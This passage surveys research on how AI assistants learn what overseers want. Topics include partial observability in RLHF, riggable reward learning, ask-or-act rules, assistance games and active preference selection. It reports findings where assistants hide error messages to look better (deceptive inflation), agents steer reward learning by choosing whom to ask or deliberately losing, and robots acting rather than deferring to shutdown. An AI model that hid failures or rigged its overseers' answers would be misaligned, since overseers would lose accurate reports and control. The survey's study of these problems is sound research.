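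Asking doesn't avoid the theorem, because a person's policy includes their answers to questions. If the assistant asks "Did you refuse that fare by mistake?", the answer "no" is more behaviour, and a planner that produces mistaken refusals can also produce mistaken accounts of them. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay about inferring what people care about from their behaviour, one participant suggests starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The reply is that this assumes people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about that subject. The assumption may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the data.

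The theorem matters when an assistant is supposed to correct its overseer's mistakes, or to do better than the overseer in cases they judge badly. It is no obstacle if the assistant only has to predict which claims the overseer will approve.

Yet people infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a learner given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

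In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even stronger. The two goals are exact opposites here. An observer would normally find out which one she has by seeing what she does once she knows Bob's cards, but this works only if the observer assumes she will then act in line with her goal.

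Alice's reasoning would be further evidence. A procedure that calls when the estimated chance of winning is above one half suggests she wants money, and one that calls when it is below one half suggests she wants Bob. But someone would have to establish which process in her brain represents the chance of winning.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a more specific assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and attention. A learner that assumes this can treat a habit as a way to save effort, and can give more weight to decisions that followed long deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also cite evidence that people's shared assumptions have limits, including a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

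### What the overseer cannot see

Even an unbiased overseer can judge only what they know about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a learner fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the system to score highly on that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of the behaviour.

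In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software and the overseer reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log, which the overseer may prefer to one full of errors. If the overseer isn't suspicious enough, the learned reward function favours hiding failures. They call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the system looks better than it otherwise would and the overseer overestimates it by more.

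An overseer who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If the overseer takes silence in the log to mean a skipped job, the assistant learns to print pages of detail that the overseer would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value so that the overseer underestimates its performance less.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happens completely determines what the overseer sees. They prove that any policy that is optimal under the learned reward function but not the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a policy that is optimal under the true reward function but not the learned one.

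The standard method goes wrong partly because it assumes that the overseer sees everything, but even a learner that knows exactly what the overseer sees and believes may be unable to infer their values. In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the overseer reads that log and thinks the two cases are equally likely. If they value an ordinary success at 10 and a success with suppressed errors at 6, their feedback reflects the average, 8. They would give the same answers in every comparison of logs if they valued an ordinary success at 0 and one with suppressed errors at 16, but an assistant that acted on those values would always suppress errors. With more comparisons, the learner can estimate the average more precisely, but it still can't determine the two separate values.

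The general result has the same form. Let G list the true value of every possible course of events. Let B be a table with one row for each thing the overseer might see, giving the probability they would then assign to each course of events. Their feedback depends only on the product BG. The learner therefore can't detect a change G′ to G if BG′ = 0 and some reward function could produce that change. If zero is the only such change, feedback determines G up to an added constant.

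A different kind of observation can separate the values behind the average. Suppose a second type of log also lists the assistant's commands, so the overseer can tell when the assistant suppressed errors. Feedback on this log reveals the 6, and the learner can then work out the 10. Lang and Forré (2025) generalise this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that overseers judge features, such as success or concealment, rather than whole courses of events. The ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

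Information about the overseer's beliefs can also make mistaken feedback useful. Lang and Forré discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, a hand in front of the ball could appear to be holding it, and evaluators approved. A learner that accounted for this false belief could attribute the approval to grasping, which the evaluators thought they had seen.

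In practice nobody can specify an overseer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity to begin with, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also ran four simulations in which the standard method failed. A learner that accounted for the overseer's limited view found the best policy in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had left the values ambiguous.

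Asking about described cases can avoid part of this problem. An overseer can answer "Would you accept an installation that hid its errors?" without having to notice one. But the learner must describe the case truthfully, and the overseer must be able to evaluate it. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who sees every line of an attempted mathematical proof and might still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

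### Answers from many people

Developers usually train a model on answers from many people, who may want different things. Suppose a company asks its staff to compare a basic hotel, a mid-range one and a luxury one. Half the staff value each step up in comfort at 2 units, and the other half value it at −2. If they choose according to the noisy formula with β equal to 1, the two groups' choices cancel out and every hotel wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if the staff had no preferences.

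Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this kind of cancellation to prove that pooled two-way comparisons can't identify how tastes vary in a population. Adding more people doesn't help if each person answers only one question.

Asking each person for their favourite of the three hotels does help. Among the divided staff, about 12% choose the mid-range hotel and 44% choose each of the others. Among the indifferent staff, a third choose each hotel. The mid-range hotel's share also indicates how strong the division is. If each step were worth 1 or −1 instead of 2 or −2, about 24% would choose it.

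Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per person, among three or more options, can identify the whole distribution of tastes if there are infinitely many people. The theorem requires that people score options by a weighted sum of known features and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. The options must also vary enough in every feature, and the options someone sees must not depend on their tastes.

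They tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. Learning from three-way choices predicted the opposed personalities' preferences with 58% accuracy in both cases, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. For the third personality, two-way choices did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Part of the gain for the opposed personalities may arise because choosing among three options gives more information than choosing between two.

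Two-way questions can work if the learner keeps track of who answers them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons identify one person's weights, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine the less demanding option of asking some people the same question twice. When the divided staff compare the mid-range and luxury hotels, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but the same person contradicts themselves only about 21% of the time. Indifferent staff contradict themselves 50% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate of self-contradiction is exactly half of their measure of lasting disagreement. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's tastes. Someone who remembers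 a random answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference.

A 50–50 result can also arise when people have no preference but the form makes them pick an option. A learner can find out how many such people there are by letting them abstain, but not by repeating the question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a learner must do both to determine the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference.

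Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), all users value the first of two responses at 0.5. Of these users, 90% slightly prefer the second response and value it at 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The first response has the higher average value (0.5 against −0.1), but the second wins about 56% of pooled comparisons because each person's answer counts once, however strongly they feel.

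Even the choice of options to compare can change the result. In another example from the same paper, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and the second response wins very narrowly. Adding a third response that is neither group's favorite puts the first ahead, because the second group still ranks the first response above the third, while the first group ranks the second response last. A learner that decides which comparisons to request can therefore affect the pooled ranking even if everyone answers honestly.

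### Questions that steer the answer

This influence is a more serious problem when the learner can gain from a particular answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. The agent is scored by the reward function it ends up with, so it can score well by steering the learning towards one that is easy to satisfy.

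In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will score 10 if the goal is banking and only 1 if it is medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises this score asks the mother, and so determines the answer by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule this out. A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In symbols, the sum

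Σ P(h|π) P(R|h) R

over all complete histories h and reward functions R must not depend on the policy π. The same must hold from every later point in the process. P(R|h) is the probability that the process assigns to R after history h.

The stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. There must be facts about the environment μ that determine how likely each reward function is, and the history may matter only as evidence about those facts:

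P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

The sum here is over all possible environments. The table applies both conditions to the child.

| What the parents would say | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| Either answer from each parent, independently and with equal probability | Yes | No |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", for certain | No | No |

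In the second row, the child can't predict either answer, so it can't push the result in a chosen direction. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on which of them it asks. In a simulated version where the mother's answer was correct, the agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected true score was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that treated only the mother's answer as authoritative.

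An unriggable process can allow an agent to reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can switch the goals so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent benefits from the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

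Riggable processes led to stranger behaviour in the simulations. One agent knew the mother would say "banker" but still walked over to ask her, because its goal would change only once it heard the answer. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", another agent avoided them and went for the money, because its goal stayed half banking until it asked. Its true score was −0.1, while an agent that accepted the known answer scored 0.9.

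A learner that chooses its questions is exposed to this problem because its actions affect which answers it receives. A learner that reads a fixed file gets the same data whatever it does, so the expected reward function can't depend on its policy. Gold's requesting learner can't steer the outcome either, because every verdict is about the same fixed target. An overseer's answer, by contrast, may depend on the question's wording, the time of day or which colleague the assistant asks.

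Observation is safe only if the learner can't affect the behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. These systems influence their data without asking any questions. A learner that does ask questions has no incentive to influence the answers if developers reward it only for accuracy and let it act on the results later.

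Armstrong and colleagues also propose a remedy for agents that learn and act at the same time. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time could write the function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, nothing the agent does can change the answer, but it has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose. The remedy also conflicts with human control, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

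### Preferences that form in the answering

An uninfluenceable learning process requires the answers to be about some fact. But an overseer may have no preference on an unfamiliar question until the assistant asks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In its model, a person evaluates the options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides.

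Suppose an assistant asks whether to book a flight or a night train, and the overseer has never weighed speed against emissions. The overseer may settle on trains if the assistant mentions emissions first, or on flights if it first mentions an early meeting. Either way, they may then answer every later question consistently, so the assistant will reach a stable guess and meet Gold's definition of success. Two assistants could therefore start with the same person and identify different targets.

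This is plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that satisfying the preferences people express is an inadequate test of a system that helps form those preferences. A system that respects people's choices and one that shapes what they want could both pass that test.

A person may also be unable to rank some options. In an example from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither without finding them equally good. A small bonus for one option, such as an extra 100 dollars, would decide the choice if the two were exactly equal, but it may change nothing if the values are too different to compare. An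 assistant could test for this by offering such a bonus and letting the person abstain, whereas a forced choice would record a preference the person doesn't have.

The paper also objects on philosophical grounds that preference is a "thin" concept, because it shows only that one option ranks above another and not why. Concepts such as honesty and health are "thick", because they describe something as well as evaluate it. An overseer might approve a 90-dollar dinner because of the client, the late hour or a medical diet. The approval alone doesn't show which, and each reason has different implications for the next claim. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. For an expense assistant, these might include honest bookkeeping, even if the overseer would prefer to let a false claim through.

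A system would still have to learn such standards from people who make mistakes, see only part of what happens and disagree. But one conversation is less likely to change a standard many people have agreed on than a preference one person is still forming. The objection also matters less for questions about routine matters, such as a spending limit the overseer set long before the assistant arrived.

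Another response is to accept that people's values are unsettled and ask them how they would like to settle them. A participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that an AI system could first learn the conditions under which a person wants to think through their values, such as a safe environment and protection from outside pressure. It would then learn only from the values the person reached under those conditions. This proposal still relies on the person's first answers, which may be mistaken or depend on how the system asked.

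## Models of when a question is worth the overseer's time

Gold's learner can ask any number of questions because the model doesn't count the time it takes to answer them. If each question takes some of the overseer's time, the learner has to decide which ones are worth asking.

### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose an assistant is about to make a payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is a mistake, L the loss if it is, r the probability that an answer from the overseer would correct the mistake, and c the cost of the question. Asking prevents an expected loss of p × L × r, so the assistant should ask when

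p × L × r > c

Suppose a question takes one minute of the overseer's time, worth one dollar, and the answer would prevent any mistake. If there is a 2% chance of a 500-dollar mistake, asking saves 10 dollars on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 0.1%, asking saves only 50 cents on average, so the assistant should act without asking. Asking and acting are equally good at 0.2%.

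Even questions that pass this test can take up much of a working day. If the assistant handles 200 payments a day, each with a 2% risk, it will ask 200 questions, and the overseer will need three hours and twenty minutes to answer them. The questions prevent 2,000 dollars of expected losses and take 200 dollars' worth of the overseer's time, assuming the last minute of attention is worth no more than the first.

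The rule also assumes that answers never make the outcome worse. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of mistakes but also rejects 1% of correct payments, and that a wrong rejection also costs 500 dollars. The benefit of asking about a payment with a 2% risk falls from 10 dollars to 4.10. If the overseer rejects 2% of correct payments, the benefit is negative, so an assistant that always obeys the answer would do better not to ask, even if questions were free.

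Decision theorists have a more general version of the rule, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to agents built on language models. Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. If the answer to question q is y, the beliefs become b_y. The value of the question is then

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

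where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost. An answer that can't change the action has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. There is no point in asking whether a traveller prefers window seats if only aisle seats are left.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of tasks in which guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10. An agent that is 90% sure loses an average of 0.1 points by guessing in the first task and 1 point in the second. If asking a question deducts half a point and would reveal the correct answer, the agent should ask only about the disease. With a penalty of 0.01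 per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

Both versions of the rule depend on the learner's own estimate of the risk. If an assistant estimates a 2% risk as 0.1%, it will make all 200 payments without asking. It will make four mistakes a day on average, losing 2,000 dollars to save 200 dollars on questions. It also won't receive the answers that would have shown that its estimate was wrong. Dong and colleagues get their probabilities by prompting a language model to state them, so a model with misplaced confidence will make the wrong decision even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

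### When questions compete for attention

If answering questions tires the overseer, each question has a second cost, because it makes later answers less reliable. Suppose each question lowers by 0.2 percentage points the chance that any later answer that day corrects a mistake, and 150 more questions will follow, each about a payment with a 2% risk of a 500-dollar mistake. A question asked now then reduces the value of each later one by 2 cents, or 3 dollars in total. Adding the direct cost of 1 dollar brings the question's total cost to 4 dollars.

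In general, if each question lowers the reliability of later answers by δ, the assistant should ask when

p × L × r > c + δ × Σ pⱼLⱼ

where the sum covers the questions still to come that day. A 0.5% risk of a 500-dollar mistake justifies a question at the end of the day, when the price is one dollar, but not in the morning, when it is four. Real fatigue may not follow such a simple pattern, but any decline in quality is a reason to save the overseer's attention for the most serious doubts.

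Questions can also delay one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one overseer. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the overseer. It may also have other work to do in the meantime. The overseer is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the overseer, answering and waiting. Answers are always correct, so the model covers delay but not fatigue.

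Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, and one loses 4 units per period of waiting while the other loses 1. If the overseer is available half the time, the more urgent agent's question makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average and lose 2 units. An agent can't calculate this loss from its own task alone.

The order in which the overseer should answer two questions can depend on whether there is a third. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. With only these two tasks, the overseer should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the overseer can give, the overseer should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A will probably not need the overseer.

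An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the overseer has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is minimising total cost. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses its overseer's time.

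Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. They also prove that its cost is at most twice the optimum when only the overseer can supply the missing information. But the agents must know how likely the records are to contain an answer. An agent that overestimates that likelihood will keep searching when it should ask.

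### When an answer also helps later decisions

An answer is worth more if the learner can reuse it. A 0.1% risk of a 500-dollar mistake doesn't justify a one-dollar question, but if the same doubt affects ten payments, one answer saves 5 dollars on average. The assistant should ask before the first payment, since an answer that arrives after the ninth can help only with the tenth.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues study this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At each step, their learner chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward, which incurs a fixed penalty c. It tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never observes, minus these penalties.

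In the simplest version, the learner chooses repeatedly among K options for a known number of rounds, n. The best strategy is to ask the overseer for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be worthwhile in the next, because the learner will have learned nothing new and will have one round fewer in which to use the answer.

The learner can't decide when to stop asking by calculating the value of just one more report. Suppose the overseer liked three of four meals from caterer A and one of two from caterer B, and the learner orders from the caterer with the better average. One more report, good or bad, about either caterer wouldn't change its choice, so the calculated value of asking is zero. But three good reports about B in a row would change the choice, and the overseer could benefit for years.

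An exact calculation has to consider every state of knowledge the learner might reach. For K options and n rounds, the number of these states grows as n^(2K), which is about a trillion for two options and 1,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose an approximation. The learner estimates how many answers in a row it would take to change which option it ranks first. It keeps asking while the total penalty for that many questions is small enough compared with the loss it expects from committing to the current top option. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) instead searches ahead through possible sequences of actions and answers.

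Learning is slower in the worst case when the learner must pay to observe rewards. Regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option without paying, then grows as n^(2/3) over n rounds, compared with n^(1/2) when observations are free. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference arises when two options are almost equally good and the learner needs many observations to tell them apart. Trying the slightly worse option adds almost no regret if observations are free, but here every observation adds c. The average regret per round still falls to zero as n grows.

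A learner that knows how its environment works can avoid some questions. Krueger and colleagues point out that every game of chess includes the opening position, so a player gains nothing by asking how good that position is. Similarly, an assistant has no reason to ask how much its overseer dislikes an airport that every available route passes through.

The model assumes that answers arrive immediately, that each question carries a known, constant penalty, and that the learner can ask only about what it has just done. Permanently stopping questions is also risky if the learner's initial assumptions were wrong or the overseer's preferences change, because the learner will get no further answers that could reveal the problem.

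Answers can also teach a learner about the person giving them. An expert who always underestimates hotel prices by 20% is useful once the learner knows to correct for this. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) shows that an expert's answers may be worth buying even if the learner's early corrections are poor. If a fixed rule describes the best corrections, the total error from learning them grows only logarithmically with the number of answers bought. But the learner has to see the true outcome after each answer. This is possible with hotel prices, because the bill eventually arrives, but there is often no independent check on what an overseer wants.

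### Assistance games

An assistance game treats asking as one way to help someone whose goal is uncertain. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out an early version. The assistant's score depends on the human's real goal, not on the human's approval, so the assistant benefits from learning that goal and needs no separate incentive to ask.

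If the human's way of behaving is fixed, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). The human's goal is then a hidden part of the environment, and answers are evidence about it. An optimal plan includes a question exactly when the information is worth more than the time the question takes.

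To interpret the human's actions, the assistant has to know how the human would have acted with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Humans can also choose actions that teach the assistant about the goal. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human and robot did better when the human did this than when the human acted as if alone.

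*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose the robot's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 7, because the human stops the plan when it would do harm.

If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, the robot's choice depends on how uncertain it is:

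| Risk of harm, according to the robot | Expected value of acting | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 8.99 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot defers only if it is uncertain. But an uncertain robot doesn't always defer. In the second row, the robot is slightly uncertain and still acts. If the real risk is 30%, it chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 5.7, because it believes the first is better.

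Early assistance games had few possible goals because they were hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human. Laidlaw and colleagues used far more goals, in a game where an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Each change to a block earns a point if it is correct and loses one if it is not.

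A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced assistants that built almost nothing, apparently because most of their early attempts lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the house and the human's next actions, and planned ahead using its predictions. With a simulated human, their assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert.

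These results show that assistance games can work with very large numbers of goals, but the assistant had no way to ask a question in words. It learned from watching participants and from their corrections. For example, when a participant removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others. It also depended on a good model of human behaviour. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real participants' actions poorly.

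*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to conversation. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists possible interpretations of a request and simulates how the user would answer a question about it. It also considers acting first and letting the user correct the result. If an action has a 10% chance of being wrong and undoing it costs 3 dollars, acting first costs 30 cents on average, which is less than the cost of asking if a question costs one dollar. If the mistake would instead cost 500 dollars and nobody could undo it, the assistant should ask. The user must also notice mistakes for corrections to work, which is unlikely if, for example, the assistant has hidden error messages.

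In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more time to reason. The models seemed to use the extra time to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the request. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a series of questions, as in the example of the two caterers.

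### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Many learners estimate risks by trying actions and seeing what happens, which is unacceptable if a single mistake could be irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell them apart. In the paper's setup, the learner can ask a mentor at any time to show what the mentor would do in the current situation.

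*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Even a small constant risk per step is too much by this standard. A learner that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

The first result is negative. If the mentor's policy can be anything, a learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into more sections than the learner has questions, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner has to guess in most sections and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and over enough steps these risks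 add up to near-certain catastrophe.

A learner can do better under two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family that the learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Spending limits are such a family if the claims don't concentrate too heavily on particular amounts. Second, what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. With a limit of 50 dollars, paying 51 must be only a small mistake. If paying 51 would break the law, the assumption fails unless the learner's measure of similarity places 50 and 51 far apart.

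The learner then asks at random from time to time and uses the answers to decide which of the possible policies to follow. These random questions limit the number of mistakes. The learner also asks when the chosen policy proposes an action that the mentor has never demonstrated in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits how serious each mistake can be.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the time horizon grows, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee by proving that the learner's average reward also approaches the mentor's, even though some actions have permanent consequences. Both papers assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed however often the learner asks. The guarantee is much less valuable if the mentor is careless.

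The share of steps on which the algorithm asks a question can fall very slowly. In the 2025 result, it falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the share falls to 10% after 10,000 steps with one feature, but only after 10²² steps with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

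The learner also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. The learner can therefore still be wrongly confident, this time that a situation is familiar. For example, it won't ask about a forged invoice that closely resembles a regular supplier's.

Random questions offer some protection because they don't depend on the learner's confidence. Suppose the assistant estimates the risk of a mistaken payment at 0.1% when it is really 2%, and the overseer checks ten of its payments a day at random. On average, the overseer will find the first mistake after 50 checks, or five days. If only one payment in 100,000 would be disastrous, finding one this way would take 10,000 days on average, or more than 27 years. For mistakes that rare, the learner still has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

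## Experiments with simulated or stored answers

A learner that chooses its questions has to estimate, before asking, how useful each answer will be. Researchers have tested many ways of making this estimate when training language models, a process that can require tens of thousands of comparisons. Human judgements are expensive, so they usually replace the overseer with an automated judge. Alternatively, they use existing labels and reveal each one only when the learner asks for it.

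### How comparisons train a language model

Training starts with a prompt, such as "Can I claim for a taxi after a late flight?", and two responses written by language models. A judge picks the better one. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model, which is a network that gives each response a numerical score.

Developers can use these choices in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they fit a reward model to the choices with the formula for noisy comparisons from earlier sections. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines the score of a response y as

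r(y) = k × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model currently gives to y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, and k is a constant. Putting two such scores into the same formula gives a predicted probability that the preferred response wins. Training raises this probability by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

In offline training, the responses are fixed in advance. In online training, the model writes new ones as it changes.

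### Rules for choosing a pair

Suppose an overseer has time to compare only one of three pairs of draft replies. The replies in pair A are almost identical. In pair B, one reply answers the question and the other ignores it. In pair C, one is brief and the other detailed, and the learner can't predict which style the overseer prefers. The learner has three reward models, trained on different samples of earlier answers, and each estimates the probability that the overseer prefers the first reply in a pair.

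| Pair | Three estimates | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Expected information | Predicted gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 2 points | 0.001 bits | 0 |
| B | 93%, 95%, 97% | 95% | 2 points | 0.004 bits | 3.0 |
| C | 20%, 70%, 90% | 60% | 29 points | 0.28 bits | 0.6 |

Under *uncertainty sampling*, the learner asks about A, the pair whose average is closest to 50%. Under *disagreement*, it asks about C, where the estimates differ most. *Expected information* measures how much the answer is likely to reveal about which reward model is right, and it also selects C. All three models give estimates near 50% for A, so the answer would hardly help the learner choose between them.

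A learner that selects for a *large predicted gap* queries B. It can already predict the answer, but a clear contrast may still be useful for training the language model.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists other families of rules, including ones that favour the answers expected to change the model most. Uncertainty can also determine whom to ask. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model judges most pairs, and a stronger language model judges those the reward model is uncertain about.

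### Mixed results from the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games by asking for comparisons of short video clips. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked about those on which three reward predictors disagreed most. In some tasks, agents performed better when the pairs were chosen at random instead.

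The timing of the questions mattered too. When the agent got all its answers at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The early clips had not covered the situations it reached later.

A dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated these mixed results and found that the benefit of active selection depends strongly on the environment and the task. The benefit can also depend on how many answers the learner already has. In a simulated running task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a learner that started with 50 answers scored 41.6 when it chose later questions by disagreement among its reward models and 34.2 when it chose them at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial answers, probably because the reward models were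 too poor for their disagreement to be useful. It was also smaller with 100, which were enough to learn a good reward without careful selection.

The amount of behaviour a question covers may matter more than how the learner picks the question. In the control tasks of *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over random choice, while the amount of behaviour in each question made a much larger difference. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more helpful per comparison.

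### Training a model and learning what the judge prefers

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report large savings for language models. They collected responses to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models of very different sizes. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two responses, and the large language model Qwen 3 235B judged which was better. A group of reward models learned from these judgements and guided the next selections.

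Melikidze and colleagues then used the finished sets of pairs to train a chat model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. Both started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The table shows how much each improved. The chat model's score, an average over four tests, started at 0.506. The reward model's score, which measures how well it recognises better responses, started at 0.290. They disregard differences below 0.008 for the chat model and 0.02 for the reward model.

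| How the pair was chosen | Responses to judge per prompt | Gain of chat model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
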